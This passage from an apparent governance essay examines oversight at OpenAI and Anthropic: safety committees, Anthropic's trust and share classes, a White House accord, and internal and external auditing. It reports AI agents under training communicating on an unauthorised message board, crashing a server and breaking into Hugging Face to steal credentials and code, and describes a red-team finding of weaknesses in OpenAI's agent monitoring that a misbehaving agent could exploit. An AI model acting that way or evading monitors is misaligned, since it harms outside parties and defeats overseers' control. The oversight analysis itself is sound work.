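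Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee operates, and it is probably also evidence that the committee affects decisions. He was under oath and described specific acts. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has only asked for delays that barely disrupted their plans.

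Musk lost the case six days after Kolter testified. The jury found that he had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, Fortune (2026) reported. The trial therefore produced useful testimony about how OpenAI governs itself but did not decide whether its directors had betrayed the mission. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Decoder (2026).

From the day Kolter testified, AI agents that OpenAI was training exchanged messages on an improvised message board that they were not supposed to have. Not For Private Gain (2026) reconstructs what followed. On 27 June, OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious activity to one of the company's tests but advised that it did not have to be stopped. On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its cyberattack tests. About 700 agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other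 developers, and stole credentials and private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

A veto over releases would not have helped, because no release was involved. The committee's remit also covers how OpenAI develops models, and the committee could have demanded stricter isolation or a halt to the tests. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation.

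The committee may have too few people. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have any staff of their own. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, but they work for the company that the committee oversees. When a lawyer asked Taylor whether the foundation had safety researchers, he replied that the company "ensures safety" and that the foundation makes grants. The foundation is not a research body, but a committee that must judge a model's safety needs someone to check what the company tells it.

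In August OpenAI paused some training and testing because its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills, and OpenAI released the model that week. OpenAI's safety framework had not yet specified safeguards for models at that level, and Not For Private Gain objects that the company was therefore devising them as it went along.

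The committee had the final say over Astra, according to CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). In practice, it could veto the chief executive's decision. The same report noted that Kolter had made no public comment on the summer's incidents.

Later in September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributes the delay to worries among the company's researchers. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She said it had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. No evidence links the decision to the committee.

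In July, OpenAI added two directors who sit on both boards and run companies that are OpenAI customers. The board also gained one more independent member, Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September and became a director of the foundation. Stokel-Walker reports that he attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, which seems to satisfy the condition about a second separate director. Christiano said on joining that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

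### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, had left by early October 2026 after three and a half years. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) adds that he wants AI developers to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant. He repeated to NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

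Robinson criticises OpenAI's method of "iterative deployment", which means releasing models, watching for problems and improving the safeguards. He calls this trial and error. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that it "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety and security measures. That does not answer him, because improving safeguards after each failure is the method he was criticising. OpenAI could have given a better reply by pointing out that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra only days earlier.

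Robinson's inside knowledge of the release process gives his criticism weight, though people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of employees. Other senior staff also left. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI, less than a year after promising it 20% of the company's computing power. Its departing co-lead, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Next Web. OpenAI disbanded another such team in February 2026. By mid-August, the head of safety systems, the head of ethics and a former leader of AI safety teams had also left, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Kolter testified that other teams had taken over some of the disbanded teams' research.

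In 2023 OpenAI's employees could overturn a board decision because nearly all of them threatened to leave at once and had somewhere else to work. Safety staff who resign one at a time don't have that power. They can tell the public what they saw, but the company can replace them.

### Two explanations of the board's defeat

The simpler explanation is that the directors handled Altman's firing badly. They gave no examples of what he had done, did not prepare Microsoft for the decision, and chose an interim chief executive who soon wanted him back. WilmerHale's findings support this explanation. A board with a documented case, a willing successor and a few senior managers ready to defend the decision would have had a better chance of making it last.

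But a better explanation might not have won over the staff. Sutskever knew the case against Altman as well as anyone and had voted to remove him, and Murati had her own complaints about his honesty, yet both signed the letter. They may have signed only because the company was already collapsing, in which case better preparation could still have saved the board's decision. Even so, their signatures suggest that people could believe much of the board's case and still want Altman back.

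The other explanation, that no board can hold out against the people who supply its money and labour, is too strong as a general rule. Toner and McCauley came close to this view in *The Economist* in May 2024, when they argued that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. But boards dismiss chief executives quite often, and companies that depend on investors survive it. OpenAI's case was unusual because its largest investor also supplied its computers and offered jobs to its entire staff, a combination few boards will face.

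Records from that weekend could help to separate the two. If Microsoft and the other investors asked for reasons and turned against the directors only when they got none, poor explanation was a large part of why the directors lost. If the investors were working for Altman's return before they asked, it probably was not. Someone with access to the payroll could also check whether employees with valuable shares signed the staff letter sooner than recent hires with few. Comparing other dismissals of founders would help too, if the comparison included boards that prepared carefully and still lost.

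Until someone does that work, the most defensible view is that the directors prepared badly and might have failed even with good preparation. OpenAI has since become more dependent on outsiders. Altman testified that the company had raised about $175 billion, and under the 2025 deal it agreed to buy a further $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, Fortune (2025) reported.

Employees and investors can accept a delayed model more easily than the dismissal of a chief executive, because employees keep their leader and investors lose some weeks of revenue. The committee's power to delay models may therefore survive even though the power to dismiss did not. Kolter's two delays are consistent with this, but they would be much stronger evidence if OpenAI disclosed how long each one lasted and what it cost. The best evidence would come from a halt lasting months, on a model that investors were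 counting on, with the committee's reasons published at the start. If staff and investors accepted that, the case for blaming the 2023 directors' methods would be much stronger.

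## Anthropic's trust, founders' votes and stock-market listing

OpenAI's directors did not depend on investors for their seats, but they still lost to employees and investors in 2023. At Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, a trust chooses most of the directors. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, it added a special share that gives its founders just over half of the other votes. Together, the trust and the special share leave ordinary shareholders with almost no say. It is less clear what would happen if the trust and the founders disagreed, because they have not yet done so in public.

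### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to give its directors reason to weigh the public's interests as well as shareholders' when a decision could affect people far outside the company. The trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic. It holds a single share, called Class T, that lets it elect and remove directors. Under the original plan, described in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust would first choose one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The trust now chooses four of seven.

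The trustees elect their own successors to one-year terms, but the founders helped pick the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four current trustees; the fifth seat is empty. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety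 body.

Anthropic kept the trust agreement secret for three years, so for most of the trust's existence the public had to rely on a safeguard whose rules it could not read. As late as 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, described the agreement's terms as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements with its prospectus, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

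### Seven seats, one of them empty

The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, set out who held the board seats on 7 October, before the listing:

- Holders of common shares had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president.
- Investors with voting preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi.
- The trust had elected Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis.
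- The trust's fourth seat was empty. Jay Kreps had resigned from it in May.

For more than four months, the trust's directors held only three of the six occupied seats, one short of a majority. If the board had split evenly, the chief executive would normally have had the deciding vote. The trust still had the power to appoint a majority, but its trustees had not filled the vacant seat.

### What the prospectus gives to whom

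The listing changed who elects the other three directors. Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) filed on 26 October, divides the company's stock into five classes.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the three directors the trust does not choose | No |
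| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders' 50.1% does not shrink when Anthropic issues more stock or when they give their shares away. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. By the filing's figures, the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's votes. The Class F share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

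The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust should gain influence as the founders leave. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, adds that the board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Shareholders would need several years to change the board.

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the votes of Class A holders will generally not affect the outcome of director elections or other shareholder votes. It also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI.

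That duty to balance does not put the mission first, so Anthropic's directors, unlike OpenAI's, may weigh profit even when they decide on safety and security. Delaware law also gives them wide discretion over the balance and lets only shareholders with a minimum stake sue over it. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

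The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. Reuters had reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion.

### Who would win three disputes

The trustees cannot forbid the chief executive from releasing a model they consider too dangerous. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus denies them authority over day-to-day management and strategy. Bilanz describes the trust as able to block important decisions, and the trust does receive advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But to stop a release, it would normally have to act through the directors it elects.

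If the trust has filled all four of its seats, its directors can outvote the other three by voting together, but they lose if one of them sides with the founders. If one of the four seats is empty, the vote could tie at three to three, and under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive would then decide. The trustees could fill the seat or replace a director they were unhappy with, but Anthropic might release the model before they found someone.

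The exception is a release that Anthropic justifies mainly by "marginal risk". Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the trust must explicitly approve such a release. This gives the trustees a direct say, but only while the company keeps the rule.

A dispute is easier to settle when the chief executive wants to delay a model and investors want it released. Investors can sell their shares, but they cannot outvote the founders or replace the trust's directors.

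If the trust's directors wanted to dismiss the chief executive, four united directors would again win, because a board majority can do that. The founders could not respond by voting those directors out, because only the trust elects and removes them. If the board split three to three, Amodei could not break the tie, because the chief executive loses the deciding vote when he has a conflict of interest, according to loops. He would still keep his job, because a tied motion ordinarily fails.

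Amodei could remain a director even if he were dismissed, provided the other founders backed him, because the founders' votes fill three board seats. He would probably also have many allies among the staff. Anthropic's share structure doesn't prevent a staff revolt like the one at OpenAI, but it makes one slightly more costly for employees. Rijo reports that they lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor.

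The outcome of a fight over the trust itself depends on who can rewrite its powers. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter allowed the Class T share to become ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. Despite this apparently strong protection, loops suspected that the trust agreement contained another way to dissolve the trust. AI Lab Watch, which follows the safety practices of AI companies, had already argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it.

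Mowshowitz, having read the prospectus, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. If so, they would not need support from outside the company. This would also weaken the trust's position in the other two disputes, because trustees who tried to stop a release or remove Amodei would have to consider whether the founders and staff might then remove the trust's powers.

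Many employees joined because of the mission, so they could be an effective check if the founders wanted to abandon it. But they would be a poor check on a popular founder whom the trustees no longer believed. They also own shares, so they may gain from the decisions that the trustees are meant to question.

### How the Responsible Scaling Policy changed

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the policy said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if safeguards fell behind. Employees compared this commitment to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast. One longtime critic says they made the comparison to him more than a dozen times.

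Anthropic has since loosened several of its commitments. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard for such models to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy and dropped the commitment to stop even if competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told *Time* magazine that such promises made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic offered regular risk reports instead, some with outside review.

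Under the 2024 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trust's formal role is only to advise, and Anthropic does not publish the advice.

The trustees may have agreed that the old promise was unwise, because a company that pauses alone may lose its influence while the danger continues elsewhere, and a risk report that outsiders can criticise may be more useful than a vague threat to stop. They may also have objected and lost, or thought it was not their place to object. The public evidence is consistent with all three possibilities. It does show that the trust's existence did not keep Anthropic's best-known safety commitment in place, which matters because the commitment was supposed to hold when it became hard to keep.

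### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the listing, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. Amodei said Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

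This was more than some readers had expected from the prospectus. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read it to mean that Anthropic would let outside evaluators in but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Anthropic then slowed down alone, soon after listing and at some cost to itself, which is good evidence that safety concerns can still change its decisions.

Anthropic's six-week training delay probably has little effect on the wider danger. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Such a short postponement is unsurprising, because Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' work continue. The estimate comes from a model and covers only timing. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next system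 much harder to steal or misuse, the delay could reduce harm in ways the estimate leaves out.

The delay is stronger evidence about Amodei than about the trust. He announced it himself, and there is no public sign that the trustees asked for it or that the board voted on it, though he may well have consulted both. Because Amodei himself wanted to slow down, the delay did not test whether the trust can restrain a chief executive who wants to go faster.

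The founders' special share probably did not decide the matter either. Shareholders do not usually vote on training schedules, and the chief executive of an ordinary listed company could also have postponed training for six weeks. The share would matter more if the delays grew long enough that investors wanted a new board.

### Protection from investors, and from founders

Anthropic argues that it needs this structure because investors punish the kind of patience its mission may require. In a draft prospectus described by Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), the company calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which weakens their motive to chase the share price, and the special share lets them give it away without losing control. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks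 Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the plan. People who bought shares afterwards knew, or could have known, about the founders' control.

This is a reasonable argument for keeping power from investors, but a much weaker one for giving it to these seven people. At the expected valuation, a founder who gave away 80% of those 240 million shares would still have more than $4 billion in stock. The founders also run the company, and even a founder who sincerely believes in the mission can be wrong about whether a model is safe, so their judgement about a release is part of what someone independent should check.

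The structure also mixes the two roles in smaller ways. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of the usual independence rules. According to KSL, Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, who already chairs the board, on the nominations and governance committee. The trust appointed both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Liddell and Narasimhan. They are independent of the founders but are not AI specialists, so they will depend on others to tell them what the models can do.

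Before the prospectus appeared, AI Lab Watch complained that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The complaint needs updating, since the trust has appointed directors and public shareholders cannot now remove them. But it is still fair when applied to the founders, because no one outside the company knows of a case in which the trust made them act against their wishes. Such a case might have happened in private, and a trust that chooses directors well may rarely need a public fight. However, there would also be no known cases if the trustees always deferred to the founders.

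Some critics worry that guardians of a mission have too much freedom. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that the people guarding the mission of Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker that Unilever owned, "could do whatever they wanted" however much it hurt Unilever. Trustees who elect their own successors could become unaccountable in the same way. Anthropic seems to address this by letting founders and employees overrule the trustees, but this makes the trust weakest against the people it most needs to be able to resist. A better safeguard would be one that the founders could not use alone or with their staff, such as review by a court or public official.

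Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Berkeley Law professor* (2026) that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". Some of it would be easy to set up. The trust could fill its vacancies within a fixed time, publish its advice on each change to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and report how often it disagreed with management. It could also hear directly from outside assessors, such as the staff of the non-profit METR who now work inside Anthropic.

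None of this would remove the commercial pressure from Anthropic's contracts. Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting stock, but they also supply Anthropic's computing power, and Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. Anthropic can easily afford to wait six weeks, but a year-long halt might put Google's funding at risk, even if the trustees, the founders and every director supported it.

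## Internal audit and outside assessors at frontier AI developers

The directors who oversee OpenAI and Anthropic depend largely on the chief executive's staff to tell them whether the safeguards work. A board can get a second opinion from internal auditors, who report to it directly, or from outside assessors. In September 2026 six companies promised the White House that they would have both.

### The White House Accord

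President Trump and the six companies' leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which mainly makes chips. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. The accord is two pages long and calls for four layers of checks:

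1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this, receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

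The second layer resembles internal audit in the three lines model, and its team would also report to the board committee. But in Mascellino's account only the outside auditor and the board committee must be independent, so a company could staff the second layer with people whose pay and careers depend on the managers they check.

The accord has no legal force, deadlines or penalties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells such audits and would gain from rules that favour established firms, but she is right that the accord leaves these points undefined.

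The signatories agreed on some deadlines when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has until 31 December to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

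This timetable brings in the auditors a month before the standards they would presumably audit against. The wording has also changed. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* has both the internal team and the auditor "monitor model safety". Monitoring models is different from checking whether the company's controls work, and a team that monitors models is itself one of the controls an auditor should examine. Companies that follow the December wording literally could add monitoring without having anyone audit it.

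So far the voluntary White House AI safety accord has mostly produced promises. The six companies had already put several of its practices in place (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*), so the accord may get credit for things that would have happened anyway.

### What internal auditors would do

Schuett argued for the accord's second layer three years earlier, in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). He thought internal auditors could find risk practices that do not work, such as a test that staff skip when a launch is near. They could also give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, because they would report to it directly and not through the people who run the tests. Finally, they could be a contact point for whistleblowers, so an employee with worries like David Robinson's could go to them instead of resigning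 and writing for a magazine.

Schuett also described the limits of internal audit. Engineers have to stop work to answer auditors' questions and find records. The benefits depend on whether the auditors can recognise bad practices, which is hard in a field with few settled practices. Senior managers can also capture the auditors. Some companies, for example, use internal audit as a training post for future managers, who then spend a year or two examining people they hope to work for. Christ, Masli and colleagues (2015), in *Rotational internal audit programs and financial reporting quality*, found that companies with such schemes had less reliable accounts.

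No rule requires most frontier developers to have internal auditors. The New York Stock Exchange requires the companies it lists to have them. Nasdaq, where Anthropic trades, proposed a similar rule in 2013 but withdrew it after companies objected.

In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues examined how to design an internal audit function for frontier developers. A company that wants one must decide its scope, who staffs it, what it can access and whom it reports to, and each choice has drawbacks.

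- **Scope.** Auditors can examine the safeguards on one model, a process that covers every model, or the way the company makes decisions. The first is easiest to test. The last matters most when a launch date is at stake, and it brings the auditors into conflict with the most senior people.
- **Staffing.** Few people know both auditing and machine learning. A developer can train its own, hire a firm, or keep a small team that brings in specialists. An outside firm may know more, but it will hear less office talk about which rules people ignore.
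- **Access.** Auditors cannot judge how well a company protects an unreleased model without seeing sensitive details, and every extra person who sees them is a security risk. Reading documents on the premises and leaving with no copies reduces the risk at some cost in speed.
- **Reporting.** The obvious recipient is the board committee responsible for safety. At OpenAI, this would give the Safety and Security Committee the staff it seems to lack.

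### One audit of one control

As an example of this kind of audit, suppose a developer's AI agents do much of its internal work, and its software raises an alert when an agent does something suspicious. The control being audited is a rule that an engineer must review every alert within 24 hours and stop the agent if the alert is serious.

The head of audit puts this rule in the annual plan because a missed alert could do serious harm, and the board committee approves the plan. The software raised 1,200 alerts in the last quarter. The auditors cannot reconstruct them all, so they draw 60 at random. If engineers had mishandled 5% of the alerts, the sample would include at least one of those about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.954), so the auditors are fairly sure to notice a failure at least that common.

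The auditors then compare the time of each alert with the time of its review. Engineers reviewed 51 of the 60 alerts within a day and nine (15%) late. Allowing for sampling error, the share of late reviews for the whole quarter is probably between 7% and 27%. Seven of the nine late reviews fell on a weekend, when one engineer was on duty. The auditors also ask a specialist from another team to judge the same 60 alerts without seeing what the engineers decided. The specialist disagrees about two and thinks the engineer should have stopped the agent in one of them. The auditors also check a list of agents from the computing bills against the list in the alert software, because a review of alerts cannot reveal an agent that nobody was monitoring.

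Their report sets out the rule, what happened, the likely cause and what could go wrong as a result. The head of monitoring agrees that there is a weekend problem and promises a second engineer by May, but disputes the specialist's judgement about the agent. The head of audit includes the dispute in the report and sends the report to the board committee.

A good committee would ask the head of monitoring and the specialist to explain their disagreement, rather than just note the report. It might also forbid risky tests at weekends until the second engineer starts, which would be a decision effect. In June the auditors sample 60 new alerts. If engineers reviewed 59 of them on time, the auditors close the finding. If another nine were reviewed late, the committee has to decide what to do about a manager who broke a promise.

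By the same arithmetic, if engineers mishandled only 1% of alerts, a sample of 60 would include none of the mishandled ones more than half the time. Sampling is a good way to find habitual mistakes, but it is poor at finding the one mishandled alert that leads to a disaster. To find that alert, auditors would have to pick out the most dangerous alerts and read every one.

### Whether better auditors mean better controls

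Most research on this topic concerns accounting. US law requires listed companies to disclose "material weaknesses", which are gaps in their controls large enough to let a serious error into the accounts. In *The Role of the Internal Audit Function in the Disclosure of Material Weaknesses*, Lin, Pizzini and colleagues (2011) compared these disclosures at 214 companies with details of their internal audit. Companies were less likely to disclose a weakness if their internal auditors were better educated, built quality checks into their own work, audited activities related to financial reporting, and checked whether managers had fixed earlier problems.

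Two other good practices, grading the results of each audit and coordinating with the external auditors, were associated with more disclosures. Lin and colleagues think these practices help a company find weaknesses that already exist. If so, good internal audit can raise or lower the number of known problems, depending on which part of the work is better, and a board that judged its auditors by that number could easily reward the wrong ones.

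Other studies found similar results. *Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management* (Prawitt, Smith and Wood, 2009) scored audit departments on features such as experience, training and whether they reported to the board's audit committee, and found less manipulation of profits at companies with higher scores. *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (Ege, 2015) found less misconduct by managers at companies with better internal audit, even after accounting for the quality of the board and the external auditor.

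Coram, Ferguson and Moroney (2008) found, in a fraud survey of 491 organisations in Australia and New Zealand, that those with internal auditors were more likely to detect and report theft by their own staff. Organisations that kept at least some of their internal auditing in-house were more likely to do so than those that outsourced all of it. This is some reason for an AI developer to employ a few auditors of its own, even if it hires outside specialists for the technical work.

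All four studies are correlational, so selection may explain part of what they found. Together with the German survey of audited business units, they still make it likely that competent internal audit improves ordinary controls. They give much weaker support for the idea that it would reduce catastrophic risk from AI. An accountant can check a figure against an invoice and a published rule, but there is no equivalent rule for how much testing is enough before releasing a model that might help someone make a weapon. The finding about follow-up probably applies best to AI developers, since checking whether a manager fixed a known problem depends more on persistence than on theory.

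### How much an outsider can vouch for

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise. It also warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to build tests of AI systems that reliably measure what assessors want to know, which means that even an entirely independent assessor can be wrong.

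The word "audit" can also cover anything from a week of reading documents to months inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep and secure access to non-public information. To distinguish between kinds of audit, the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which range from an audit of particular systems over a limited period (AAL-1) to continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer were trying to deceive the auditor (AAL-4). It recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

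The levels help a reader judge how far to trust a clean report. At the bottom of the scale, an auditor largely has to trust that the company has handed over the right documents, so an honest report that everything was in order would mean little if the company had left out its worst test results. The upper levels are still mostly a research programme, since nobody has shown how to rule out deception by a company that controls its own computers and logs.

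The accord could have used such a scale to specify a minimum. Because it did not, a developer can meet the third layer with an audit of any depth, even one too shallow to reach AAL-1.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Within seven weeks of signing the accord, both Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would let outsiders work inside their companies for long periods. Anthropic described its arrangement with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026. Six METR staff have access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

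OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models; Transluce, which builds tools for examining models; and Goodfire, which studies their internal workings. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication.

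These terms are much better than those of an ordinary consultant, whose contract often forbids publishing anything. They also differ from one another in ways that matter. An agreed scope may leave out the subject that most needs attention, while employee-like access makes it easier for an assessor to come across a problem that nobody asked about. OpenAI, however, works with four organisations that use different methods, so one may notice what another has missed.

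Redaction is harder for outsiders to judge. Developers have good reasons to hide some details, since a report on weak security could help a thief, but they can also label as confidential much that is merely embarrassing. It would help if assessors stated publicly how much the company had removed and whether they agreed that it was necessary. Requests for delay raise a similar problem, because the assessor may refuse but has to keep working with the company afterwards.

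Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is fair for access, but bank examiners work for the government and the bank cannot remove them, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation. They also cannot order changes, so their influence depends on managers, directors or the public paying attention to what they write.

METR now has people in both companies, so it can compare them, which few others can do. But two of the leading developers therefore depend on the judgement of one small organisation, and a method that fails to detect a danger at one company will probably fail to detect it at the other.

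### METR's test of OpenAI's monitoring

The best public evidence that outside assessors find problems comes from a smaller exercise. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published on 22 October 2026, METR described a test of the system that OpenAI used to monitor AI agents working inside the company, as it stood on 21 July. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had deep access for three weeks. They found several weaknesses that a misbehaving agent could exploit. They also found that, when their testing began, the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

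Also in October, OpenAI reported in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every such run, and every evaluation, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Two people had found serious gaps in three weeks, and within about three months the company had widened its monitoring to cover the most obvious one.

That is good evidence of operation and fairly good evidence of a decision effect. The evidence is weaker because OpenAI had another reason to act. Its agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month, July, and that incident would probably have led OpenAI to extend its monitoring even without METR's advice. Still, the researchers could tell OpenAI which parts of the system were weak, which it would not have learned from the incident alone. It is unknown how much the changes reduced the danger. A second test on the same terms would help show whether the weaknesses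 remain.

The exercise worked partly because the researchers tried to defeat the control instead of checking whether it existed. An auditor with a checklist could have correctly recorded that OpenAI had a monitoring system and that staff used it. An audit of controls meant to stop an intelligent adversary should include someone who tries to get past them as an adversary would.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

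A developer that hires its own auditor can replace it with a more lenient one. This gives the auditor a reason to be lenient, both to keep the client and to attract other developers who may read its report. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's false accounts, as a reason to expect auditors to protect their reputations. Auditors do have that incentive, but Andersen approved the accounts even though it had as much reputation to lose as any firm. In 2000 it earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it.

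Price competition adds to the pressure. The commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that rules for auditors would protect those who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. Its writer, like Desai, has an interest in the outcome, but such undercutting is plausible because a buyer who only needs a certificate will tend to choose the cheapest auditor.

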